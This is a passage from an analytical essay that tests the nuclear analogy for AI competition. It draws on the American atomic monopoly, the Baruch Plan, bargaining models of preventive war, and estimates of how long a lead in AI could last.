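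The critics' objections weaken her fourth area least, because it mostly concerns nuclear power stations. In many countries, companies run these for profit under a regulator and have to show that the risk is acceptable before they can start. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) likewise argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

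### How comparisons affect judgement

Hatz assumes that readers are careful enough to notice the differences and learn from them. Psychologists have found that irrelevant details in a comparison can also influence people.

The psychologist Thomas Gilovich, in *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), gave political science students a made-up crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democracy, and asked what the United States should do. All the students got the same relevant facts, but the incidental details differed. In one version the briefing was in Winston Churchill Hall, refugees fled in railway boxcars, and the president came from New York, like Franklin Roosevelt. In another the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War, refugees fled in small boats, and the president came from Texas, like Lyndon Johnson. Students who read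 the version that echoed the Second World War recommended stronger intervention.

The name of a building is no reason to choose a military policy. But if the name of a hall can affect the advice students give, the name "Manhattan Project" can probably affect advice on AI, and official documents have used that name in the AI debate. The effect may be weaker in a real cabinet, which has weeks to think and experts to consult, than among students answering a questionnaire with nothing at stake.

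Barbara Spellman and Keith Holyoak studied what people do with a comparison they are given. For *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?* (1992), they questioned American undergraduates during the first two days of the 1991 Gulf War. They told the students to suppose that Saddam Hussein corresponded to Hitler, and asked them for the best Second World War match for Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, the United States and President Bush.

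Most students who knew the basic history either matched the United States with itself and Bush with Roosevelt, or matched the United States with Britain and Bush with Churchill. Few mixed the two by matching Bush with Churchill and the United States with itself. The students wanted the whole set of relationships to fit, and more than one set of matches met that requirement.

In a second experiment, students first read a short history of the war. All the versions were broadly accurate, but each favoured one set of matches. Describing parallel relationships, such as who had attacked whom and who felt threatened, changed the students' answers considerably, while only making Bush and one of the wartime leaders look alike had little effect. So surface details may bring a case to mind or influence a judgement, as in Gilovich's experiment, but relationships seem to matter more when people work out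 who corresponds to whom.

A country far ahead in AI could stand for Germany in 1940, the power that others had to join forces against, or the United States in 1941, the rich partner that others were desperate to have on their side. This is a serious difficulty for anyone using the Second World War to think about AI, because both comparisons fit a country with a large lead but imply opposite policies for Japan or France. The right comparison depends on what the leader intends, which can't be learned from the history.

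Khong's study of Vietnam shows similar habits among people with real power. He argues that an analogy helps a decision-maker do six things: define the situation, assess the stakes, find a possible response, and judge whether that response will work, whether it is right and what could go wrong. In 1965 the most influential analogy was with the Korean War. It suggested that American troops could stop a communist takeover, but also that China would enter the war if the United States escalated too far. Khong argues that this explains why Johnson chose gradual bombing and a limited build-up rather than withdrawal or an all-out attack.

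George Ball, the under secretary of state, did list the differences in 1964. The United States had fought in Korea with a United Nations mandate, in support of a stable government, against an obvious invasion. None of this was true of South Vietnam. Ball lost the argument. Khong concludes that policymakers tend to choose a comparison for its surface resemblance and then keep it when the evidence turns against it. Khong worked from documents and interviews, so he can't rule out other causes as an experiment could. But Gilovich used very different methods and reached similar findings.

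### A way to test an analogy

*Thinking in Time* (1986), by Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, recommends that officials write down similarities and differences before relying on a past case. Ball's experience suggests that this isn't enough. A list doesn't show which similarities and differences matter, so the next step is to ask which of them caused the outcome of the past case. After that, it helps to try a rival case that leads to a different answer.

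Take the claim that only a few countries will ever have the most advanced AI, because only nine have the bomb. The likenesses are real. Both technologies are dangerous, both need a scarce input, and two rival powers lead in both. The important thing is whether AI shares the causes that kept the number of nuclear states low:

| Why few states have the bomb | Does this apply to AI? |
|---|---|
| The explosive material is hard to make | Partly. Advanced chips are scarce, but a finished model is easy to copy |
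| The superpowers pressed other states to stop | Partly. A leader could withhold chips |
| Many states could rely on an ally's weapons | Partly. A leader could rent out its AI, and could also cut off access |
| Bombs are expensive and earn nothing | No. Companies and countries expect AI to pay for itself |

None of the four applies fully, so nine is a poor estimate. But three apply in part, so discarding the case would also be wrong.

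Critics have proposed several other comparisons. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI would behave like earlier information technologies rather than like a weapon. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, also uses a nuclear comparison, but likens AI's dangers to nuclear winter rather than to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack. McNamara, in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, thinks the debate has picked its examples too selectively, and that a wider look at arms control turns up both useful and irrelevant parallels.

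Encryption software is a good alternative analogy for predicting how many countries will have advanced AI. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export for much of the 1990s, but the software spread around the world anyway because it was useful to business and anyone could copy it. If advanced AI followed the same pattern, most countries would have it within a few years.

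The bomb and encryption lead to opposite predictions about how many countries will have the best AI, mainly because of hardware. A bomb needs material that few states can make, whereas encryption runs on any computer. The bomb is the better guide if the best AI continues to need huge data centres for its most important work, but encryption is the better guide if a copied model can soon do that work on a university's computers.

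## What the American nuclear monopoly bought, and how long it lasted

Even if most countries eventually get the best AI, whoever has it first might gain something before then that the others can't undo. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, and Bostrom thinks it had a decisive military advantage then or could have got one. Historians can now check this, because the American government has declassified the size of its early arsenal and what its officers expected the bombs to achieve.

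### A very small arsenal

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official number of bombs for each year. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of American historical statistics, gives higher numbers:

| | 1945 | 1946 | 1947 | 1948 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
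| Department of Energy | 2 | 9 | 13 | 50 | 170 |
| Gartner | 6 | 11 | 32 | 110 | 235 |

The counts may differ mainly because they are for different times of year. Germain (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Design*, a history from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, notes that people usually quote the official figures as of 30 June. If Gartner's are for 31 December, the two sets form one series from 1946 onwards that rises every six months: 9, 11, 13, 32, 50, 110, 170 and 235.

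On that reading, the United States had no more than 13 bombs until the middle of 1947, almost halfway through the monopoly. It stored them as parts, and a crew of 39 needed more than two days to assemble one, according to the historian David Alan Rosenberg in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) reports that in 1947 the armed forces had no crews to assemble the few bombs they had. Someone in the room recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned this.

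Production was slow partly because of technical trouble at Hanford, where reactors made the plutonium. It sped up after tests in the Pacific in the spring of 1948, which proved a design that got about 75 percent more explosive power from the same material. By the official count, the arsenal grew by 120 bombs in the year to mid-1949, more than two-thirds of its total by then.

Aircraft were scarce too. In early 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers modified to carry atomic bombs, and they needed bases in Britain or elsewhere overseas to reach most Soviet targets. In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered his crews to make a practice attack on an airfield near Dayton, Ohio. None of the crews completed the mission as planned. Germain counts 264 nuclear-capable aircraft by July 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

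### What the planners expected

In September 1945 the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 atomic bombs and ideally 466, which General Groves thought excessive. By 1947 military planners believed they would need about 400 to defeat the Soviet Union, according to American Diplomacy. The official stockpile that year was about 3 percent of that number.

The most careful study of what the bombs could do came near the end of the monopoly. In October 1948 the secretary of defence asked for an assessment of the current war plan, which began with atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities over about 30 days. A committee of six officers, two each from the Army, Navy and Air Force, reported on 12 May 1949. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) expected the attacks to kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and reduce Soviet industrial capacity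 by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently.

They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought most of its people would be angrier at the United States and more willing to fight. The Red Army could still advance rapidly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East. It would weaken later, as the bombing of refineries left it short of fuel.

These estimates assumed that every bomb would reach its target, because a separate study was examining the chances of delivery. That assumption was optimistic, given the results of the Dayton exercise. On the other hand, the Navy and the Air Force were then competing for money for aircraft carriers and bombers, so Navy officers had an interest in doubting what bombers could do. The Joint Chiefs of Staff broadly accepted the findings, but they expected the oil industry to suffer more than the average and treated the forecast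 of Soviet morale as informed opinion.

The committee's forecast is believable, though, because the Soviet Union had kept fighting Germany in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million citizens, ten times as many as the committee expected the bombs to kill. Bostrom's reading group disagreed about whether a few bombs on Soviet cities would have been decisive, but the American officers with the best information thought that even a much larger attack would not be decisive.

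Harmon and colleagues still wanted to use the bombs early in any war. They considered the advantages of doing so "transcending", since nothing else could do such serious damage so quickly, and recommended preparing to deliver as many bombs as possible. The United States could therefore probably have won a long war, but that is far from being able to disarm the Soviet Union or make it obey by threatening to disarm it.

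Bostrom's weaker claim, that the United States could have gained a decisive advantage, is harder to dismiss. The official US stockpile reached 1,169 warheads in 1953. If the government had put its best engineers on bomb production in 1945 instead of letting many of them go home, it might have had several hundred by 1949. But it was bringing its armies home and cutting its budget, so this would have required a very different policy from the start.

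### Byrnes, Stimson and the foreign ministers

Stalin did not know how few bombs the Americans had, so the United States might have gained something by bluffing. James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. He wanted more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria, which the Red Army occupied. At a reception he joked to Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the stalling went on.

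Molotov made jokes of his own about the bomb and conceded nothing, and the meeting ended without an agreement. When the ministers met again in Moscow in December, Byrnes gave way on the Balkans, agreeing to recognize both governments if they took in a few non-communist ministers. In return, the Soviet Union agreed to help set up a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

Henry Stimson, the retiring secretary of war, had warned Truman against this approach, saying that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only deepen Soviet distrust. Allison, in *The National Insecurity of AI*, describes Stimson's alternative as sharing the monopoly with the Soviet Union and Britain so that the three could supervise nuclear weapons everywhere. In his memorandum, Stimson was a little more guarded, suggesting that the United States stop making bombs if the other two agreed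 not to make any.

Iran is a better case for American leverage. Soviet troops stayed there past the agreed deadline of 2 March 1946 but left by early May. Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Stalin had reasons to leave that were unrelated to the bomb. Iran had complained to the United Nations and had promised the Soviet Union an oil concession, which the Iranian parliament refused to approve once the troops had gone.

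### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, Truman's representative on the new UN commission, offered to give up the monopoly. An international authority would control uranium mines and every plant that could help make a bomb, and would license and inspect safer work such as research reactors. No great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a state that broke the rules. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

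The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps. It would have had to reveal its mines and laboratories, and stop its own project, while the United States still had its bombs. Even after the United States gave them up, its scientists would know how to make more. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb and destroying all stocks before any inspections. That would have disarmed the United States without giving it a way to check whether the Soviet Union was cheating.

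The commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, so the abstention was enough to end it. Soviet physicists had started their country's first nuclear reactor on 25 December.

Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the Baruch Plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. They infer that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. This seems right, but a fairer plan might have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, and there is little sign that he would have given it up for any promise.

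The Baruch Plan is a closer precedent than the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China, because the United States proposed it to its main rival while still ahead. The Soviet Union refused because it expected to catch up, which it later did.

### Berlin

On 24 June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals between western Germany and the western half of Berlin. The United States, Britain and France were about to create a West German state, and Stalin hoped to stop them or force them out of the city. The blockade lasted almost eleven months, and throughout that time the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons.

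Truman chose to supply more than two million West Berliners by air. In July 1948 he also sent about sixty B-29s, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain. Newspapers recognized the implied nuclear threat, but none of these aircraft had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. Soviet fighters harassed the transport planes without shooting them down. Stalin lifted the blockade on 12 May 1949 in return for another meeting of foreign ministers, and the Western powers went ahead with creating West Germany.

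The monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade, which continued for ten months after the bombers arrived in Britain. By the time it ended, the airlift had proved able to feed the city, and a Western embargo was hurting East Germany. The bomb may have been one reason Stalin left the transport planes alone. But shooting them down would have risked war with the United States, which had the world's largest economy and would have been a dangerous enemy even without atomic bombs.

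Gar Alperovitz argued in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) that the bomb encouraged Truman to take a harder line over Eastern Europe. His book gives stronger evidence that Americans expected the bomb to give them leverage than that it did. David Holloway finds in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force, but that it also made him less willing to compromise because he was afraid of looking weak.

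Marc Trachtenberg gives the bomb more weight, arguing in *A Constructed Peace* (1999) that American leaders could risk founding a West German state because they expected to win a war if one came. His argument explains how the United States could make large commitments in Europe after sending most of its army home, which the other accounts leave out. On this view, the monopoly helped the United States hold on to Western Europe, a lasting gain, but did not get the Soviet Union out of any part of Eastern Europe.

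### Counting threats

Four years of one country's diplomacy is too little evidence to establish how useful a nuclear advantage is, so political scientists have studied larger sets of cases. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined just over 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001. In each, a state demanded that another give something up or change its behavior, and threatened force if it refused. Threats by nuclear states worked about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons don't make such threats more likely to succeed.

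Their explanation is that a nuclear threat is rarely believable when the aim is to take something. Using the bomb would badly damage the attacker's reputation and might ruin whatever it wanted, and few demands are worth that. A threat to use the bomb in self-defence is much easier to believe.

The 20 and 32 percent figures are hard to compare directly. The non-nuclear group includes the 1930s, when German threats against small neighbours often worked. A list of threats also omits cases where a state got its way without making one. Suppose a nuclear state wants something from ten countries. Five give in as soon as it asks. It threatens the other five, and one gives in. A list of threats would show one success in five, or 20 percent, although the state got its way in six cases out of ten. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to correct for this with statistical methods and still found no advantage, but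 no correction can fully recover unrecorded cases.

Other studies find that the bomb does help. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), used a database of international crises and found that nuclear states were more likely to prevail against opponents without nuclear weapons, which was the situation during the American monopoly. This finding and Sechser and Fuhrmann's can both be true, because a state can prevail in a crisis by keeping what it already has, and Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only demands for change. Together the findings fit the 1940s quite well, when the United States kept West Berlin but Byrnes could not get free elections in Romania.

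Scholars also disagree about whether a state benefits from having more weapons than a nuclear-armed rival. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, argues that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American advance, and that the United States could never keep its superiority or make use of it. Matthew Kroenig disagrees that superiority could not be used. His *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) covers 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. The side with more weapons won a little over half the time, and the side with fewer won about 15 percent. He thinks a state that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war will run greater risks, which would let it bid higher in the kind of auction Fearon describes.

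Sechser and Fuhrmann object that 20 crises is a small sample, and that Kroenig's analysis counts each one twice, once from each side, which makes the sample look larger than it is. The United States was also the stronger side in many of them for reasons besides its warheads. Both sides had the bomb in all 20, so none took place during the American monopoly. Kroenig's study is better evidence about the 1950s and 1960s, when the United States had thousands of bombs and the Soviet Union had far fewer.

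The most important demand a leader in AI could make is probably that a rival close its most advanced projects. Both the statistics and the Baruch Plan suggest that demands for a rival to change something it considers vital usually fail. But a leader in AI could have better tools than Truman did. It might be able to disable a data centre without killing anybody, and a threat to do that would be much easier to believe than a threat to destroy Moscow.

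### How the monopoly ended

American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build its first bomb varied widely. In 1945 Groves spoke of up to twenty years, because he thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw American war research, expected a Soviet bomb in three or four years. They were right, but the government relied on other forecasts. From 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency gave mid-1953 as the most likely date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible one. It repeated this estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test.

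Spying saved the Soviet Union years of work on the bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave his courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. American writers often estimate that stolen secrets saved three to five years. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which would mean they saved two or three. His estimate is probably more accurate, because in September 1951 the Soviet Union tested a design of its own that was lighter than the American bomb it had copied and about twice as powerful.

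The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most important secret, that a bomb would work. Soviet physicists had been studying the problem on a small scale since 1943. Two weeks after the attack, Stalin gave them almost unlimited resources. That same month, the US government published an official account of how it had made the bomb, from which any other country could learn what methods were worth trying.

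But four years and two months passed between Fuchs's report and the Soviet test, because the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build an industry to turn it into plutonium. Its first production reactor started in June 1948, and the test came fourteen months later. Britain took even longer. It decided in January 1947 to build a bomb and tested one in October 1952. Some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but their knowledge did not make up for Britain spending much less than the Soviet Union.

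The American monopoly therefore ended mainly because the Soviet Union, a large industrial state, knew the bomb was possible and was willing to pay for one. Without spies, the monopoly might have lasted six or seven years instead of four. The Soviet Union then needed several years to build an arsenal and the means to deliver it. The American stockpile passed 1,000 weapons in 1953, and the United States probably had a larger lead in usable nuclear force after its monopoly ended than at any time during it.

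### How long an AI lead lasts

In late 2026 the strongest public AI models are American. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail them by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of about four to fourteen months. The American nuclear monopoly lasted seven times as long as that average lead.

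Comparisons like these usually rely on models that companies have released. If an American company waits three months to release a model while Chinese companies release theirs at once, the real gap is three months longer than it looks. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, so the public figures probably understate their lead.

The public gap is short partly because of distillation, in which a company sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The company gets some of the benefit of the leader's research without seeing the model itself. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model, to make much smaller models far better at mathematics and programming.

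In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Its figures show large-scale copying, but not how far behind these companies would be without it.

Distillation would shorten a lead much less if the leader stopped selling access, because rivals need a model's outputs to distill it. A company would lose a great deal of money by keeping its best model to itself, but a government seeking dominance might accept that loss. Today's gap between companies competing for customers may therefore be a poor guide to the lead such a government could hold.

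A secret model could still leak. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in a study Hatz covers, argues from the Manhattan Project that key ideas would get out even under security like that of Los Alamos, leaving rival teams close behind. A thief who took the finished model would also skip the four years that the Soviet Union spent turning Fuchs's description into a bomb. Rivals would still benefit, too, from learning that something is possible. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem before answering, in September 2024 and hid most of the reasoning. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests. OpenAI suspected distillation, so it is hard to say how much of DeepSeek's speed came from copying and how much from knowing what to aim for.

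A shortage of chips is the closest thing in AI to the Soviet shortage of plutonium. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips, and China had about 15 percent. If each country used its whole share to run the same stolen model, the United States could run about five times as many copies. That would matter more for research or economic growth than for a cyberattack, which might need only a few thousand copies.

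### What a short lead could buy

Copying by rivals makes an AI lead shorter than the nuclear monopoly, but the leader could start using it much sooner. Two years after Hiroshima, the United States still had only about a dozen bombs. A company that trains an AI model already has a data centre full of chips, so it can run many copies the day the model is finished. Starting sooner helps most in hacking and AI research, and much less where the leader has to build factories or train soldiers first.

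AI research is the most important case, because it could make a short lead larger. Suppose the leader reaches a level of AI at which research goes three times as fast, and its rival reaches the same level seven months later. In those seven months the leader makes 21 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The rival then speeds up too and stays seven months behind, but each of those months now contains three times as much progress. If copying cuts the delay to three months, the gap is only nine months' worth. The table shows how the two effects combine:

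| Speed of AI research | Rival 7 months behind | Rival 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 7 months' progress | 3 months' progress |
| Three times as fast | 21 | 9 |
| Ten times as fast | 70 | 30 |

Copying narrows the gap between the leader and a rival, but the gap can still be large if research speeds up. If research becomes ten times faster, a rival that copies everything within three months is still behind by what would once have been two and a half years of progress. That is within the range Aschenbrenner thinks would be decisive, provided the progress produces weapons or something else the leader can use.

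This example assumes the delay stays the same number of months, but it could grow or shrink. Segal warns that the countries behind may never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves and models still need enormous amounts of computing power, energy and money. For that to happen, the delay would have to grow, perhaps because the leader has more chips for its automated researchers. The delay could also shrink if the leader runs out of easy discoveries while its rival is still copying them.

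The nuclear monopoly can't show which of these will happen, because owning bombs did not help anyone design better ones. It does show that a large lead can win very little. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and its main rival had been ruined by war, yet the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing it wanted to keep. A country seven months ahead in AI should expect to do worse unless it can act much faster than the United States did or is much more willing to use force.

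### What would settle it

The best evidence for the 1940s would be records of what Stalin told his colleagues about Iran and Berlin. A note showing that he withdrew troops or did not attack the airlift because of the bomb would support Trachtenberg's view. Most of the known records come from the American side, and the winner's memory can be unreliable, as Truman's story of an ultimatum shows. Political scientists could also look harder for cases in which a state backed down before anyone threatened it.

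AI is easier to study because the lead exists now. Outside testers could give the best unreleased models on both sides the same tests every few months. If AI-run research makes a lead grow, the gap in ability should widen even while the delay in months stays the same. If China stays close mainly by copying, the delay should lengthen when American companies block distillation or hold a model back. If it doesn't, Chinese researchers are working out most of the advances themselves.

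Neither measurement would show that a lead brings power. Evidence of that would be a government giving up something it valued, such as a territorial claim or its own AI project, because another country's AI was better. If a lead grew for years without producing such a case, it would closely resemble the American nuclear monopoly as it stood in 1949.

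## What states do when a rival is about to get the bomb

A nuclear weapon can harm other countries even if its owner never gains anything by threatening them. They have to live with the risk that the owner will use it, and they may spend heavily to protect themselves. A state that sees a rival getting close to a bomb can attack the rival's programme, build a bomb too, or adapt, for example by relying on a nuclear-armed ally. Occasionally it can pay the rival to give up the programme.

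### Paying to keep a weapon from a rival

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles. The United States and Russia had no use for them, but both paid Ukraine to give them up because they feared the weapons would spread to other countries. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) reports that the United States gave Ukraine 350 million dollars in 1994 towards dismantling the weapons and another 350 million in economic aid. Russia reportedly cancelled about 900 million dollars of Ukraine's debt.

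Jehiel and colleagues model the sale of a single weapon. Each buyer values owning it and expects a loss if another buyer gets it, and the size of that loss depends on which buyer it is. A buyer will pay at most the value it places on owning the weapon plus the largest loss it could suffer if another buyer got it.

Suppose two hostile neighbours each value a missile at 2, and each would lose 10 if the other got it. A distant third country doesn't want the missile but would lose 5 if either neighbour had it. The first neighbour would pay up to 12 to stop the missile going to the second, and only 2 of that is for the use of the missile. But the seller can make more by charging all three countries to keep the missile off the market:

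| | Seller sells to the first neighbour | Seller keeps the missile |
|---|---|---|
| First neighbour pays | 12 | 10 |
| Second neighbour pays | 0 | 10 |
| Distant country pays | 0 | 5 |
| Seller receives | 12 | 25 |

The seller does best by keeping the missile whenever every possible buyer would harm the others more than it would gain. To collect payments for keeping it, the seller has to threaten that if a country refuses to pay, the missile will go to the buyer that country fears most. All three countries would be better off if they refused to deal with the seller. But either neighbour could then buy the missile for slightly less than 2, so the boycott would probably collapse.

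The model fits a missile better than an AI system, because a company can sell copies of the same system to everyone. A government that paid a company to keep its best system from a rival would have to trust the company not to sell the rival a copy later. Jehiel and colleagues mention a similar bargain from the 1990s, when China promised not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries and the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China. China could always have made more missiles and sold them. Ukraine's bargain was safer for the buyers, since Ukraine shipped its warheads to Russia and could not easily get them back. But Russia, which had promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders, invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

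### Why a state might fight instead

War destroys lives and wealth, so two states should nearly always be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his reasons, which he calls a commitment problem, is that a state that is getting stronger can't make a binding promise not to use its strength later.

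A simplified version of his model has two periods that count equally, such as this decade and the next. In each period, two states divide something worth 1. The declining state would win a war now with probability a, and a war later with a lower probability b. Whoever wins a war now takes everything in both periods. Fighting reduces the declining state's total by c, so war now is worth 2a − c to it.

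If the declining state chooses peace, the rising state can offer it everything at most in the first period, which is worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then. That is b − c, or nothing if the declining state would expect to lose more than it gained from the war. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + max(0, b − c) to the declining state, where "max" means the larger of the two numbers.

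| | a | b | c | War now | Best peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large decline, cheap war | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Large decline, ruinous war | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Large decline, unreliable attack | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Small decline, cheap war | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.75 |

In the top row the declining state attacks, even though both sides could do better. If war also lowers the rising state's payoff by 0.1, that state can expect only 0.1 from fighting, so a deal that gave the declining state 1.8 and the rising state 0.2 would leave both better off than war. But the declining state can get at most 1 of its 1.8 in the first period. The other 0.8 has to come in the second, when the rising state is too strong for anybody to force it to hand that over.

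The second row is closer to a war against a nuclear-armed rival. With these chances of winning, the declining state no longer wants to attack if the cost is above 0.8. The last two rows show that, for it to want to attack, the attack must also be likely to work and the loss of strength it would avoid must be large.

Fearon argues that a declining state may go to war because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect its rival to attack. In his account, the American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 to stop it from gaining enough control over oil to dictate terms to its customers, not because the coalition expected Iraq to invade the United States. He also notes that the rising state can avert such a war by giving up some of its new strength. In effect, Ukraine did this when it gave up its missiles.

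Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several kinds of war that Fearon had treated separately, including surprise attacks made to gain the advantage of striking first. He adds that states may also fight because deterring a rival year after year would take more resources than trying once to remove the threat.

### The attacks that did not happen

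Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was in the position of the declining state, because its advantage would shrink once the Soviet Union had a bomb. John von Neumann wanted to attack at once. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy and be ready to fight if it refused. In a 1948 talk at a London school, he said a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb would be less terrible than one afterwards.

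The American government considered preventive war and rejected it. NSC 68, a secret policy paper from April 1950, argued that a surprise attack probably would not make the Soviet Union surrender and that many Americans would find it repugnant. That September the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, after he told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb programme in a week. President Eisenhower wondered privately in 1953 whether the United States had a duty to start a war while it could still win, but his official policy soon ruled out preventive war.

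Moral objections mattered, but so did the likely losses, since the small early arsenal would probably not have kept the Red Army out of Western Europe. In the model, heavy expected losses correspond to a high value of c.

The Kennedy administration seriously considered stopping China from getting the bomb. In July 1963 Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help to limit the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study then concluded that a few Chinese bombs would change little, since the United States would still be far stronger, and that an attack would at best delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later. The bomb used enriched uranium,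 but American analysts had expected plutonium, so an attack might well have hit the wrong plant.

In 1969 the Soviet Union was close to war with China over their border, and a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites. The reply was discouraging. In 1994 the Clinton administration planned a strike on North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, but North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul, the South Korean capital, in return. The United States and North Korea made a deal instead. It broke down in 2002, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

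### Iraq

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, after only minutes over the target. Israel's government believed Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Circumstances favoured Israel. The most important part of the programme was a single building above ground, it held no radioactive fuel that could spread over Baghdad, and Iraq was busy fighting Iran. The United States joined the rest of the United Nations Security Council in condemning the raid, but Israel faced few other consequences.

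Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used Iraqi sources to argue that Iraq's nuclear programme had been unfocused before the raid, and that the attack convinced Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret one. Iraq was still working on the secret programme when the 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American leaders promised to strike potential enemies before they attacked, according to a RAND study. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, partly to remove a nuclear threat that no longer existed. American inspectors later found no active nuclear weapons programme there. In Fearon's commitment problem, both sides know how strong they are, but a government can also start a preventive war because it wrongly believes that power is shifting.

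### Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, dropping 30,000-pound bombs on buried facilities. The attackers had an unusually good opportunity because Israel had already damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets Iran had counted on to deter such an attack.

The 12-day war severely damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plants. Inspectors also lost track of about 400 kilograms of Iran's uranium during the fighting, according to the Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program*. That uranium had been enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

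By February 2026 American and Iranian negotiators were holding talks in Geneva. The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme* recounts that Washington wanted Iran to stop all enrichment, cut back its long-range missiles and end its support for militant groups, while Iran would discuss only the nuclear questions. President Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, said Iran was probably a week from having material for a bomb, but independent experts rejected this. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel in return. There were also explosions at American bases in Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar.

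The second campaign concentrated on Iran's efforts to turn uranium into a weapon. An analysis of satellite images, reported in Iran International's *US and Israeli strikes hit Iran sites tied to nuclear weapon work* (2026), found that four to seven of the sites hit were definitely or possibly connected to those efforts. One was a complex east of Tehran that outsiders had not known about. When the analysis appeared in May, a month after a ceasefire, there was no sign that Iran had resumed enrichment.

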